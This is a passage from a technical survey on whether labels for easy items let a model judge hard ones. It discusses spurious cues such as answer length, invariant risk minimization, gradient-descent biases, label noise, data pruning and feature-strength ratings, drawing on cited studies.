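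The range of the cue also matters. Suppose the judge always reads validity correctly and computes $r + 0.5c$, where the reading $r$ and the length $c$ are again 1 or −1. With these values the total has the same sign as $r$, so the judge makes no mistakes in any easy band, and invariant risk minimization has nothing to correct if the loss only counts wrong verdicts. But if a hard proof is so long that $c$ is −4, a valid proof gets $1 - 2 = -1$ and the judge rejects it. Ahuja and colleagues prove that ordinary training and invariant risk minimization both succeed if every combination of rule features and cues in the new environments also occurs in training, and that both fail if the cues go outside their training range, even when the rule features stay within theirs.

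Their remedy is an information bottleneck, which, among accurate predictors, picks the one whose output carries the least information. In one synthetic task with three environments, it cut error from 42% under ordinary training to zero. However, *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Deng and Jia, 2022) constructs a case where the bottleneck selects the cue. The rule feature takes six equally likely values, or 2.6 bits of information, while the cue takes two values, or 1 bit. Both separate the training labels perfectly, so the bottleneck permits a predictor that uses only the cue. When the cue reverses, that predictor is always wrong, even though the rule feature has the same range as before. Length, recorded as short or long, is simpler than validity in the same way.

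Deng and Jia also show that a weaker condition than support overlap is enough. Every linear classifier that is best on the training data's rule features must also be best on those of the new environment. For instance, hard answers might have coverage scores between −5 and 5 but calculation scores at least 10 points above or below zero. These answers would lie outside the easy range, but any linear combination of the scores that fits all possible easy answers would still judge them correctly. To check this condition, a developer would need to know how both scores behave on hard questions.

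Some easy items may have the content of hard ones. Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, consider a variable $A$ that shifts hidden factors $Z$, which in turn affect an outcome. They prove that the average outcome at each observed value of $A$ does not determine the outcome at values outside that range. Their solution assumes that

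$$Z = M_0 A + V,$$

where $M_0$ is a fixed matrix and the noise $V$ can take any value. Because of the noise, even a narrow range of $A$ produces every possible value of $Z$.

Suppose $A$ is a question's difficulty rating and $Z$ is the number of inferences it needs, and that $Z$ is normally distributed with a mean of $2A$ and a standard deviation of 2. Questions rated 5 then need ten inferences on average. Questions rated 3 need six on average, but about 2% of them need ten or more, so a large labelled set of questions rated 3 includes some that need as many inferences as a typical question rated 5. A developer who keeps only the answers that people label confidently will probably discard those questions.

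### Separating what fixes the label from what changes

The results so far treat any new rule content as a problem, but they say little about how far everything else can change. Kong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Extrapolation*, split the hidden factors behind an input $x$ into an invariant part $c$, which fixes the label $y$, and a changing part $s$, which does not affect it:

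$$x = g(c, s), \qquad y = g_y(c).$$

The theory assumes that the new item's $c$ already occurs in the labelled data, while its $s$ may lie outside the familiar range. In one illustration, $c$ is a cow and $s$ is the background, which changes from a pasture to the Moon. If a model can recover $c$ from the new picture, it can reuse what it learned from familiar pictures with the same $c$. The theory covers the case where only one unlabelled item from outside the range is available.

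Their dense-shift condition covers changes that can affect every part of the input, such as a new camera angle. It requires $c$ to have finitely many possible values, and the new $s$ must be no further from the familiar range than

$$\frac{\min_{c \neq c_{\text{new}}} D(c_{\text{new}}, c)}{2 J_u}.$$

Here, $D$ is the smallest distance between two classes of item at the edge of the familiar range, and $J_u$ is an upper limit on how fast an item changes as its hidden factors change. The classes therefore have to be well separated and the shift moderate.

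For example, suppose that the valid and invalid versions of an argument are at least 6 units apart, and that doubling an answer's length moves it by at most 1.5 units. The limit is then $6/(2 \times 1.5) = 2$ doublings, which move an answer by at most 3 units, half the minimum separation. If the longest easy answers have ten lines, the guarantee extends to answers of 40 lines. Longer answers might still be classified correctly, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

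The sparse-shift condition covers changes that affect only some parts of the input. The distance of the shift does not matter if the unaffected parts are enough to determine $c$ and depend on one another closely enough for the model to group them. Even a small change can break the condition if it affects a part needed to determine $c$. For example, altering the top stroke of a handwritten 7 can make it look like a 1, and the rest of the digit does not show which it was.

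Kong and colleagues tested both conditions on synthetic data with two classes. Under dense shifts, their method was right 69–78% of the time, depending on the distance, compared with 45–59% for a model trained only on the original data. Under sparse shifts, the figures were 70–76% and 52–56%. Each figure comes from 50 runs with one new item per run, so the margin of error is around 12 percentage points. The results are precise enough to show that the method helps, but not how accuracy changes with distance. The method's accuracy is also well short of the perfect recovery of $c$ that the theorems describe.

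### Longer wording and new inferences

Kong and colleagues work with images and synthetic data, and they do not discuss difficulty. Their mathematics fits text only loosely, because text consists of discrete words and has no fixed number of dimensions. Still, their split between $c$ and $s$ helps sort the ways a hard answer can differ from an easy one.

| How the hard answer differs | What fixes the label ($c$) | Does the guarantee carry over? |
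|---|---|---|
| More explanation around the same inference | Familiar | Yes, at any length, if the lines with the inference are unaffected |
| The same inference in new notation throughout | Familiar | Yes, if the change is moderate |
| A longer chain of familiar inferences | New as a whole, familiar step by step | Only for each step separately |
| An inference that no easy question needs | New | No |

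In the first row, an easy answer might derive a bound in two lines, while a hard one does the same in two lines surrounded by three pages of motivation and examples. This is the favourable case, because a judge that finds the two lines can apply the rule it learned. But a judge that relies on length does worst here, because length has changed most.

Longer chains need a judge that checks one step at a time, but even then small error rates add up. If the judge passes 99% of valid steps and its mistakes are independent, it accepts 95% of valid five-step answers but only 61% of valid 50-step answers. It would therefore reject long valid answers more often than short ones, even without using length as a cue.

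The last row breaks the assumption that $c$ is familiar. Suppose that no easy question requires proof by induction, which shows that a statement holds for the first whole number and that each case implies the next. The easy labels then don't show what a valid induction must include. The method of Kong and colleagues matches each new item to an existing value of $c$, so it might treat a flawed induction as a valid check of a few cases. Moving to a stricter standard of proof breaks a different assumption, because the label then depends on something that changes with difficulty.

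The argument so far assumes that the judge has learned only from the labelled answers. A language model has usually been trained on many inductions before it gets labels on easy items, so the relevant range may be the one its earlier training covered. Experiments are needed to test whether those labels can bring out what the model has already learned.

### The case that easy labels are enough

The best-known evidence in favour comes from Hase and colleagues. They ran their main experiments on Llama-2 70B, a 2023 model far weaker than those available now, with four data sets: school science questions from ARC, high-school and college science from MMLU, yes/no trivia questions from StrategyQA, and word problems from GSM8K. Besides the difficulty measures already mentioned, they used question length, the kind of thinking a question demands (from remembering to evaluating), and how hard the items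 were for a group of smaller models.

They summarised transfer with a ratio called the Supervision Gap Recovered:

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}.$$

All three terms are accuracies on hard test items. "Easy" is the model's accuracy when given labelled easy items, "Hard" when given labelled hard items, and "Unsupervised" when given no labelled examples. If Easy is 58%, Hard is 60% and Unsupervised is 50%, the ratio is $8/10$, or 80%.

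The ratio was usually between 70% and 100%. In the main experiments, Hase and colleagues gave the model just eight or ten examples in the prompt. Results were broadly similar when they trained probes (small classifiers on the model's internal activations) or fine-tuned the model on 160 items, except that transfer on GSM8K was weaker under fine-tuning. They also found that training on easy items can work better than training on hard ones when the hard items' labels are less accurate. On MMLU, this happened once 10% of easy labels and 20% of hard labels were wrong.

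Hase and colleagues' explanation, that easy data draws out knowledge the model already has, accounts for this only if the data draws it out in a "hardness-invariant way". They mention that the examples may lead the model to rely on an internal representation of truth that works across subjects and difficulty levels. If so, pretraining had already covered the content of the hard questions, and the labels only had to show the model which property to report.

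The estimates are less precise than the headline range suggests. For ARC sorted by school grade, the ratio was 96%, give or take 10 percentage points. For college questions in MMLU, it was 97%, give or take 59 points, and for StrategyQA, 72%, give or take 93 points. This is partly because the ratio divides by the benefit of hard labels, which is often small, so a few answers can change it a lot. Hase and colleagues also could not rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions in pretraining.

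Transfer weakened as the gap in difficulty grew, but it remained substantial. On college science questions, the ratio was 74% when the examples in the prompt came from eighth-grade science and 57% when they came from third grade.

### The case that transfer is limited

Kordi and colleagues wanted a finer scale and a definition of difficulty that did not depend on human opinion. They sorted items into ten bands of difficulty using item response theory, the method from educational testing described earlier, which they applied to the published results of 4,354 to 5,870 models on each of six data sets. They then fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one band at a time and tested them on the other nine.

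Training on one difficulty band usually helped most on neighbouring bands. On MMLU-Pro, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on the easiest band did well on neighbouring bands but much worse in the harder half. When the gap between training and test difficulty was larger, accuracy sometimes fell below its level before training. Results also varied by data set. There was almost no gain anywhere on ARC, while transfer on GSM8K was moderate for Qwen models and small for Llama models. In their March 2026 conference paper, Kordi and colleagues conclude that neither easy nor hard training data consistently improves performance across the whole difficulty range.

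The two studies also differ in which questions they rate as hard. A third-grade ARC question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving falls in the hardest band for models, and two models with 70 billion or more parameters got it wrong. An eighth-grade question about the harm done by dams falls in the easiest band. Across whole data sets, the number of reasoning steps correlates with model difficulty at 0.49 on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH. Answer length correlates with it at 0.56 on MATH but −0.28 on MMLU-Pro.

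Hase and colleagues found that their human measures of difficulty also had fairly low correlations with one another, although models generally did worse on items that were harder by each measure. Some measures do not make sense for every data set. Hase and colleagues left answer length out of the StrategyQA experiments because it would only have separated "no" from "yes", making every answer in the easy set "no".

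### Why the two studies could both be right

| | Hase and colleagues | Kordi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Mostly human measures | Results of thousands of models |
| Bands | Two or three | Ten |
| Main model | Llama-2 70B, without instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 14B, instruction-tuned |
| Main form of training | Eight or ten examples in the prompt | Five passes through a band, updating all parameters |
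| Comparison | The same model with no examples and with hard examples | The same model before fine-tuning |

Different measures of difficulty could explain much of the disagreement. If a human measure were unrelated to what models find hard, the human "easy" and "hard" sets would contain the same mix of items that models find easy and hard. Training on either set would work equally well, and the ratio would be close to 100% even if nothing transferred from the items models find easy to the ones they find hard. The real measures are more closely related than that, but Kordi and colleagues give this kind of overlap as one reason earlier work may have overestimated transfer.

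A human measure of difficulty is still closer to the position of a developer who has only easy labels. Human and model-based measures can differ widely. For their MATH results, Kordi and colleagues used only problems from the top human level, so even the easiest band by the model-based measure contains problems that people rated as very hard.

The baselines matter as much as the measures. Llama-2 70B solved only 5% of GSM8K problems of all difficulties without examples, compared with 56% when it saw eight worked examples. Much of the gap that easy examples closed may therefore have come from the model not laying out its working properly. Suppose a model solves 5% of hard problems without help, 25% after easy examples and 30% after hard ones. Easy examples then produce 80% of the gain that hard ones do. But if an instruction-tuned version solved 25% from the start and easy training left it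 there, Kordi and colleagues' measure would show no gain, even though both models end at 25%.

Hase and colleagues tested whether examples only teach the format. On MMLU and StrategyQA, they also tried prompts with trivially simple questions in the right format, and the best real examples did significantly better than these in three of four comparisons. They do not report the same test for GSM8K, where the starting accuracy was lowest.

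The form of training is another possible explanation. Repeated fine-tuning on one narrow band can overwrite useful behavior, which a few examples in a prompt can't do because they don't change the model's parameters. Kordi and colleagues saw this on MATH, where fine-tuning on the data set's own answers or solutions made every model significantly worse. They had to replace those solutions with correct ones written by models. They also capped answers at 256 tokens when testing, which might have hidden improvements on questions that need longer working.

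### Reasoning tasks with controlled difficulty

Synthetic tasks avoid some of these problems because researchers can add steps to a question without changing the kind of inference it needs. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic problems that needed one to five steps and tested them on problems with up to 18. The table gives accuracies from the experiments that used reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers. The last column, added here, is the square of the trained model's accuracy at five steps, which is the accuracy expected at ten steps if each step were equally reliable and errors were independent.

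| Model | Five steps, before | Five steps, after | Ten steps, before | Ten steps, after | Ten steps, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 39% | 90% | 5% | 60% | 81% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75% | 98% | 62% | 94% | 96% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 66% | 80% | 33% | 53% | 64% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 98% | 98% | 83% | 88% | 96% |

Every model improved on ten-step problems without training on any. The larger Llama model's accuracy still declined on longer problems, by about as much as accumulating errors would produce. The other three models declined more than that, so their individual steps seem to have become less reliable in longer problems. Accumulating errors would cause some decline even in a model that had learned the underlying rules, though Mordig and colleagues interpret the general decline as a sign that the models struggle to learn them.

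The training method made a large difference. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions sometimes lowered accuracy on harder problems below its starting level, as in some of Kordi and colleagues' experiments. Presenting easier problems before harder ones gave no consistent advantage over mixing them. *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports another positive case, in which a language model trained on Rubik's Cubes scrambled with a few rotations could also solve some with four or five.

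These tasks resemble the third row of the earlier table, a longer chain of familiar inferences. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (Lin, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to the second row. In its problems, the model must find the shortest time in which someone can finish a set of tasks when some can run in parallel. The same problem can appear as ordinary text, a graph or computer code, and one procedure solves all three. Models trained only on graphs or code did not reliably improve on the text versions. So sharing a procedure was not enough for training to carry over reliably when the whole surface changed. Kong and colleagues' theory allows this kind of dense shift only within limits.

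Changing a hard problem's format can also make it easier to learn from. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) took open-ended problems for which a model could not produce correct reasoning to train on, and rewrote them as multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank questions. After training on correct reasoning for the rewritten versions, the model solved 11% of the original problems when the training questions had four options, 16% when they had ten, and 19% when they were fill-in-the-blank. The model therefore did better on the original problems when the training format revealed less about the answer. It may have remembered some answers, though, because it had trained on versions of the same problems.

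Most of these experiments test whether a model can produce an answer, while the maths judge only has to evaluate one. The ability to evaluate answers may carry over to harder problems more easily. Kordi and colleagues note that in Sun and colleagues' work, models fine-tuned on easy problems did not necessarily generalize to harder ones, but reward models did.

### Why accuracy cannot show what the model learned

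These accuracies don't show whether a model learned the rule. A Supervision Gap Recovered of 100% means that easy labels worked as well as hard ones, but a model could have learned the same cue from either. Suppose the style of the answer options points to the right answer on 60% of both easy and hard questions, and a model without labelled examples gets 40% right. A model that learns this cue scores 60% on hard questions whether it was trained on easy or hard ones, so the ratio is 100% even though the model has learned nothing about the subject. This could realistically happen on multiple-choice tests, since the classifier that Chandak and colleagues trained on answer options alone did about as well on MMLU-Pro as on the easier MMLU.

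Poor transfer is just as ambiguous. It may result from a misleading cue or a lack of ability, as discussed earlier, or from damage to the model during fine-tuning.

Sorting questions by models' results can also build a cue into the difficulty bands. Suppose 400 of 1,000 models follow some cue, while the other 600 ignore it and get a random 70% of questions right. If the questions are otherwise alike, about 820 models will solve each question where the cue gives the right answer, and about 420 will solve each of the others. The scale will then rate the questions where the cue is right as easy and the rest as hard. A model that learns the cue from the easy bands will do badly on the hard ones, even though their subject matter is no more difficult. Some of the decline that Kordi and colleagues found could have arisen this way, but they did not break their results down by cue.

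Suppose that, for the maths judge, length agrees with the correct label on 70% of a set of hard answers. A judge that follows length scores 70%, and so does a judge that tries to follow the rule but misreads 30% of the answers. Telling them apart requires a test on answers where length disagrees with the correct label. If the misreadings are unrelated to length, the judge that follows the rule is right about roughly 70% of those answers, while the judge that follows length is wrong about all of them.

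## Which feature ordinary training picks

In the two-band example, using length helped the maths judge because its reading of the steps was right only 85% of the time. With a perfect reading, length would no longer help, but the judge might still use it. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) asked, in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, why ordinary training produces models that rely on cues even when the rule predicts every training label.

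"Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization" studies tasks that ought to be easy. The rule feature determines the label, and its distribution is the same in training and testing. The cue has two values in training, is independent of the rule feature among items with the same label, and reaches the model as a separate input. Even under these conditions, two properties of the training data, called geometric skew and statistical skew, push a linear classifier towards the cue. Moving from easy to hard questions will usually change the rule feature's distribution as well, because the content changes, and this gives training more ways to fail.

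### Geometric skew

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a model, changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss. If a linear classifier can separate the training items perfectly, gradient descent with the usual loss gradually approaches the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training items.

Suppose the maths judge uses a validity score $v$, which is positive for every valid answer and negative for every invalid one, and a length $c$, which is 1 for short answers and −1 for long ones. If every score is 1 or −1 and all four combinations of score and length occur, the maximum-margin judge gives length no weight. This holds even if 99% of short answers are valid, because the margin depends on where the items lie, not how many there are.

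Real scores vary, however. Among thousands of short valid answers, a few will be hard to recognize as valid and score perhaps 0.5. An easy set may contain only a handful of long valid answers, and the lowest score among them could be 5. Suppose the invalid answers mirror these, so that long ones score as high as −0.5 and short ones no higher than −5. The table compares a judge that accepts an answer when $v > 0$ with one that accepts it when $v + 2c > 0$.

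| Nearest valid answers | $v$ | $c$ | Distance from boundary, validity only | Distance from boundary, validity and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.12 |
| Long | 5 | −1 | 5 | 1.34 |

Both judges classify every training item correctly, but the one that uses length has the widest margin of any linear judge, more than twice that of the other. It rejects every long valid answer with a score below 2. An answer with a score of 1 would pass only if it were short.

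The theorem of Nagarajan and colleagues makes this precise. Scale the weights so that the nearest item gets an output of 1 or −1. Let $\kappa$ be the size of the weights needed to classify only the exceptions to the cue from the rule feature, divided by the size needed to classify all the items that way. The cue's weight $w_c$ then satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{\kappa} \;\le\; w_c \;\le\; \frac{1}{\kappa} - 1.$$

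In the example, the sizes are $1/5$ and $1/0.5$, so $\kappa$ is 0.1 and the bounds are 0.37 and 9. The actual weight is 0.8. If the exceptions included answers as hard to classify as any others, $\kappa$ would be 1 and the cue's weight would be zero.

The argument holds only if larger groups of items require larger weights. Nagarajan and colleagues observed this in images of handwritten digits and in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They suspect it happens because larger samples contain more of the rare, hard items, but they have not proved this.

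In one of their experiments, a neural network was trained on photographs of cats and dogs. Most had a blue tint and a few had a green one, with no correlation between tint and animal, so a developer who compared tint with label would have found no cue. When every test photograph was green, accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points. They traced the failure to a hidden correlation between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels.

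### Statistical skew

Even when the maximum-margin judge ignores length, gradient descent can take a very long time to reach it. Take the earlier case in which every score is 1 or −1, and let length agree with the label on a share $p$ of the items. With exponential loss, which behaves much like the usual logistic loss, and weights that start at zero, the weights on validity and length after training time $t$ are

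$$w_v = \tfrac12 \ln\big[(1+2pt)(1+2(1-p)t)\big], \qquad w_c = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{1+2pt}{1+2(1-p)t}.$$

At the start, every item has the same loss, so the first steps increase the weight on length in proportion to $2p - 1$, the share of agreements minus the share of exceptions. The weight on length never shrinks afterwards. The weight on validity outgrows it, but more and more slowly, because the judge already gets every item right and little loss remains. When $p$ is 0.9, the weights change as follows:

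| Training time | Weight on validity | Weight on length | Ratio of length to validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 6.40 | 1.10 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

Training a thousand times longer, from time 1,000 to 1,000,000, only halves the judge's relative reliance on length. The remaining reliance does no harm on answers of familiar length. But if a hard proof is so long that $c$ is −4, a judge trained to time 100 would reject it even if its validity score were 1, while one trained to time 1,000 would accept it. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that relative reliance on the cue shrinks in proportion to $1/\ln t$ on any of their easy tasks without geometric skew, and more slowly when the cue is more strongly correlated with the label.

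They isolated this effect in neural networks by making two copies of a set of images and adding a cue that matched the label in one copy and contradicted it in the other. They then duplicated the matching copy until it was ten times as large. Duplication adds no geometric skew because it does not change where the items lie, but networks trained on the enlarged set still relied more on the cue. A developer who collects many near-identical easy answers could therefore make a model rely more on the cue without adding new information.

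### Noisy labels

Label noise gives the cue a further advantage. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, analysed linear models with enough parameters to memorise any training item. Such a model can fit the data perfectly either by learning the rule and memorising the mislabelled items, or by learning the cue and memorising every item on which the cue disagrees with the recorded label.

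Suppose there are 1,000 items and the cue agrees with the true label on 95% of them.

| Wrong labels | Items to memorise with the rule | Items to memorise with the cue | Extra items for the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 10% | 100 | 140 | 40 |
| 30% | 300 | 320 | 20 |

Suppose there are $n$ items, the cue agrees with the true label on a share $\gamma$ of them, and a share $\eta$ of the labels are wrong. A model that uses the cue then has to memorise $n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$ more items than one that uses the rule. Gradient descent favours the solution with the smaller weights. The rule usually needs larger weights than the cue because it is more complex, so Qiao and Low compare this increase with the increase needed for the cue's extra memorising. For example, suppose the cue disagrees with the true label on 50 items, and the rule's complexity adds as much to the weights as memorising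 30 items. The rule then gives the smaller weights when the labels are clean, but the cue does once more than 20% of them are wrong. Doubling the number of items would favour the rule again, even with 30% noise.

By this argument, accurate labels on easy items prevent some errors directly and also make the model less likely to rely on the cue. Training a judge on hard answers that experts often mislabel could encourage it to use length, even if the hard answers include more exceptions to the length cue.

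In artificial data, noise affects invariant risk minimization less than it affects ordinary training. Qiao and Low found that the method's advantage over ordinary training on coloured digits grew as they added noise. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* reports a similar result for text, where more noise made ordinary training rely more on the cue but had little effect on invariant risk minimization.

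The advantage did not appear on real photographs. Qiao and Low tested Waterbirds, a standard data set that pairs most land birds with land backgrounds and most water birds with water, and measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. Changing 10% of the labels cut this accuracy from 87% to 61% for ordinary training and from 87% to 59% for invariant risk minimization. To explain this, they suggest that pretrained networks need fewer training steps and so memorise less, that real cues may not be much easier to learn than the rule, and that the environments in some of their data sets differed too little.

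### Complexity and the strength of the correlation

Murali and colleagues' account of harmful cues, described earlier, depends on how easily a model learns the cue compared with the rule. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, controlled this relative difficulty directly with artificial data in which each example is a string of 1s and −1s. In one set of experiments, the rule was the product of ten of these numbers and the cue was the product of four others. A network takes longer to learn a product of more numbers.

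Simpler cues and stronger correlations both delayed the rule. Even a cue nearly as complex as the rule slowed it down. Part of the explanation is a short calculation. Suppose the cue agrees with the label on a share $p$ of items, and the network has learned to trust it exactly that much. Its remaining error is $1-p$ on the items where the cue is right and $p$ on the exceptions, which averages $2p(1-p)$. An untrained network has an average error of $\tfrac12$. The pressure to learn the rule has therefore fallen to

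$$\frac{2p(1-p)}{1/2} = 4p(1-p)$$

of its original strength. This is 36% when the cue is right 90% of the time, but only 4% when it is right 99% of the time.

With an unlimited supply of new items, the networks still learned the rule completely, even at 99%. With limited data, the delay led to worse results, and a developer always has a limited number of easy labels. The networks also kept the cue after learning the rule, mostly in a separate group of neurons, so high accuracy on exceptions does not mean that the cue is gone.

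LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, later proved part of this for a small neural network trained in the standard way. Their rule depends on whether two inputs match, so neither input is useful alone. The cue is a single third input. If exceptions to the cue are rare enough, the network learns the cue first, and the cue then suppresses the rule. At the end of the training period they analyse, the network is right on almost every item that fits the cue and wrong on almost every exception. Without the cue, the same amount of data would have been enough for the network to learn the rule.

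The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. In simulations with enough exceptions, the rule did emerge. LaBonte and Muthukumar explain this with a simplified model of one neuron, in which the rule grows at a rate of

$$2q(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{q}$$

when exceptions make up a share $q$ of the data. The rate is 0.40 with 10% exceptions and 0.09 with 1%. So if selecting confidently labelled answers removes nine in ten of the long valid and short invalid ones, the judge might need more than four times as much training before the rule overtakes length.

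### The few items that teach the cue

A cue can dominate a model's predictions even if it appears in very few training items. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, first trained a network on CIFAR-10 and used its errors early in training to rank the images by difficulty. They then drew a line through 100 images of one class (2% of that class and 0.2% of the training set) and trained a new network.

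A network trained with a line through the 100 easiest images of one class ended up ignoring the line. When the line was on the 100 hardest images instead, the network assigned almost every test image of another class with a line through it to the marked class. The network learned to use the line early in training in both cases, but unlearned it only when the marked images were easy.

They repeated the experiment on natural language inference by adding "never" to 100 of 57,498 contradictions. They then tested the model on sentences from the other two classes that also contained "never".

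| Training items with "never" | Accuracy on the worst-performing test group |
|---|---|
| None | 67.4% |
| 100 easiest contradictions | 55.2% |
| 100 hardest contradictions | 1.0% |

A cue is most useful on items whose content the model finds hard, as with the judge that misread the steps. Hard items also cause the geometric skew in the earlier example, where the short valid answers with scores near 0.5 tilt the boundary. If the developer removed every answer with a score between −5 and 5, the nearest short and long answers would be equally far from the validity boundary, and the maximum-margin judge would ignore length.

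Removing such items from real data also helped. In photographs of faces where only men wore glasses, leaving out the hardest 10% of the men with glasses made the network much more accurate on women with glasses. Leaving out up to 97% of the easiest ones made no difference. *Better than Balancing* also traced reliance on a cue to particular training examples, and removing them reduced that reliance. But removal may have to happen before training. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) found that networks kept a rare cue even after 70 more passes through the data without the examples they had learned it from.

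A developer who trains only on easy items may still include the most damaging ones, because "hard" in these experiments means hard for the network to learn, which need not match what people find hard to label. The ranking is also relative, so even an easy set has a hardest part, and 100 items were enough to do the damage.

Sorting by the model's own errors can also make items that fit a strong cue look easy, as in the earlier example of 1,000 models. In the natural language inference data, the easiest quarter contained almost half of the items with the cue, and the hardest quarter contained only 15%. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025) warn more generally in *DROP* that existing methods of selecting training data can produce highly biased classifiers.

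The network in the line experiment also had thousands of unmarked images to learn the rule from. If almost every easy answer fits the length cue, the judge has few items that would train it to stop relying on length.

### A rating for every feature

In 2026, researchers measured which of two features a language model follows when both fit every training label. They used 37 two-valued features of written passages, such as Spanish or English, code or prose, formal or casual, and true or false claims. In one test, they trained a classifier to separate Spanish code from English prose, then tested it on Spanish prose and English code. If it grouped these passages by language, it was following language rather than the difference between code and prose.

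The researchers could build 663 usable pairs of features. They trained on each pair in both directions, for instance separating Spanish code from English prose and also English code from Spanish prose, for a total of 1,326 contests. Most of the work used Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. They either fine-tuned the whole model or trained a linear probe on its internal activations, averaged over the passage.

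They scored each contest by the classifier's log-odds in favour of feature $A$ over feature $B$, averaged over the two kinds of test passage. They then gave every feature a strength $s$ such that

$$\text{score}(A, B) \approx s_A - s_B.$$

Chess ratings work in much the same way. If $A$ had a strength of 8 and $B$ a strength of 3, the expected score would be 5, or odds of about 150 to 1 that the classifier follows $A$.

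To test the ratings, the researchers left out one pair at a time, calculated the strengths from the other pairs and predicted the winner of the missing one. They were right for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. When one feature beat a second and the second beat a third, the first also beat the third 98.4% of the time with fine-tuning and 99.7% with probes.

For probes, there is a simple reason why such ratings work. Let $\delta_A$ be the difference that feature $A$ makes to the average activations, and $\delta_B$ the difference that $B$ makes. A probe trained on passages where the two always go together points roughly in the direction $\delta_A + \delta_B$. A test passage with $A$ but not $B$ then gets a score proportional to

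$$(\delta_A - \delta_B)\cdot(\delta_A + \delta_B) = \|\delta_A\|^2 - \|\delta_B\|^2.$$

The probe learns whichever feature changes the activations more. The size of that change explains much less about which feature fine-tuning learns. Fine-tuning was far more sensitive than the probe to small marks, such as a random string inserted once. The feature rankings from the two methods had a correlation of only 0.63, so changing the training method can change which feature the model learns.

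### Lying and sycophancy are weak features

The strongest features included the language of the passage and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy (here, going along with a user's false claim) and references to being an AI were among the weakest. In one contest, the classifier was trained on emotional passages with false claims and neutral passages with true ones. It then grouped a neutral passage with the other neutral ones, even though every sentence in it was false.

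Making the lies more blatant helped little. With fine-tuning, intensifying the losing feature moved scores towards it by about 3.7 on average, enough to reverse many close contests but not the decisive ones, where the gap was 10 to 30. With probes, scores moved by 0.2, and only one of the 663 contests changed winner. In Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model, fine-tuning gave all of these safety-related features more strength, especially harmful advice, but most remained weak.

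It worked better to add an instruction that described the intended feature and told the model to ignore everything else. With fine-tuning, this moved the result towards the named feature in the large majority of cases, and in the larger model it worked even for lying. The averaged probes barely changed, apparently because the instruction affected the model's answer but not how it represented the passage. A developer who fine-tunes the maths judge could tell it to check the steps and ignore length, but should not expect the same instruction to fix a probe.

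They also added a third group of training passages in which the two features disagreed, labelled according to the weaker one. This made the classifier follow the weaker feature on the remaining group in 69% of cases. The method consistently failed when the features differed in strength by more than about 12.7, mostly with features such as lying.

A single rating per feature does not fully predict which feature a model learns. When confident passages were happy and hedged ones sad, the fine-tuned model learned mood, but when confident passages were sad and hedged ones happy, it learned confidence. When two features were closely matched, about 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave nearly every passage the same label, and retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model learned.

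An AI system carried out most of the experiments, and the researchers did not review its code in detail. They think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but they give the overall story about an 80% chance of being right. Their main concern is that language models wrote and labelled the passages, which the researchers only spot-checked. The results are still useful as a rough guide, especially the large differences between features.

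Applying the contests' results to the maths judge takes some guesswork. Neither answer length nor the validity of an argument was among the 37 features. Lying is probably the closest to validity, since both depend on whether claims are right, and its low strength suggests that validity may also be weak. The contests also used features that were perfectly correlated in training, whereas an easy set usually has some items where the features disagree. They did not test cues that weaken as questions get harder, or whether a feature that wins on easy passages would still win on hard ones.

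### What a theory has to add to invariance

If length and validity both predicted every label in every easy band, even the full objective of invariant risk minimization would not favor validity over length. In that case, or when the developer has merged the bands and the impossibility theorem applies, the training method's inductive biases determine which feature the judge uses.

A theory of easy-to-hard generalization therefore has to describe which features training prefers, as well as which relations stay the same from easy items to hard ones. The work on skew, noise and complexity explains some of these preferences, and the ratings suggest that a developer could measure others before training. The developer would have to measure them for the method they plan to use, because fine-tuning and probing rank features differently. Even the size of the training steps can matter. *Large Learning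 Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) finds that larger steps make networks more robust to spurious cues. Two developers who use the same easy labels with different methods could therefore end up with judges that follow different features.

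## Choosing data and training methods that favour the rule

A developer who worries that a judge will learn the cue can change the training data, the training objective or both. The options depend on what the developer knows.

| What the developer has | Method | Main assumption | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cue they can name and edit | Pairs that differ only in the cue | Editing the cue leaves the correct label unchanged | The edit alters the content or adds a new cue |
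| Difficulty bands, but no named cue | An invariance penalty, or training on the worst band | The labelled bands reveal how the cue behaves on hard items | The cue is reliable in every labelled band |
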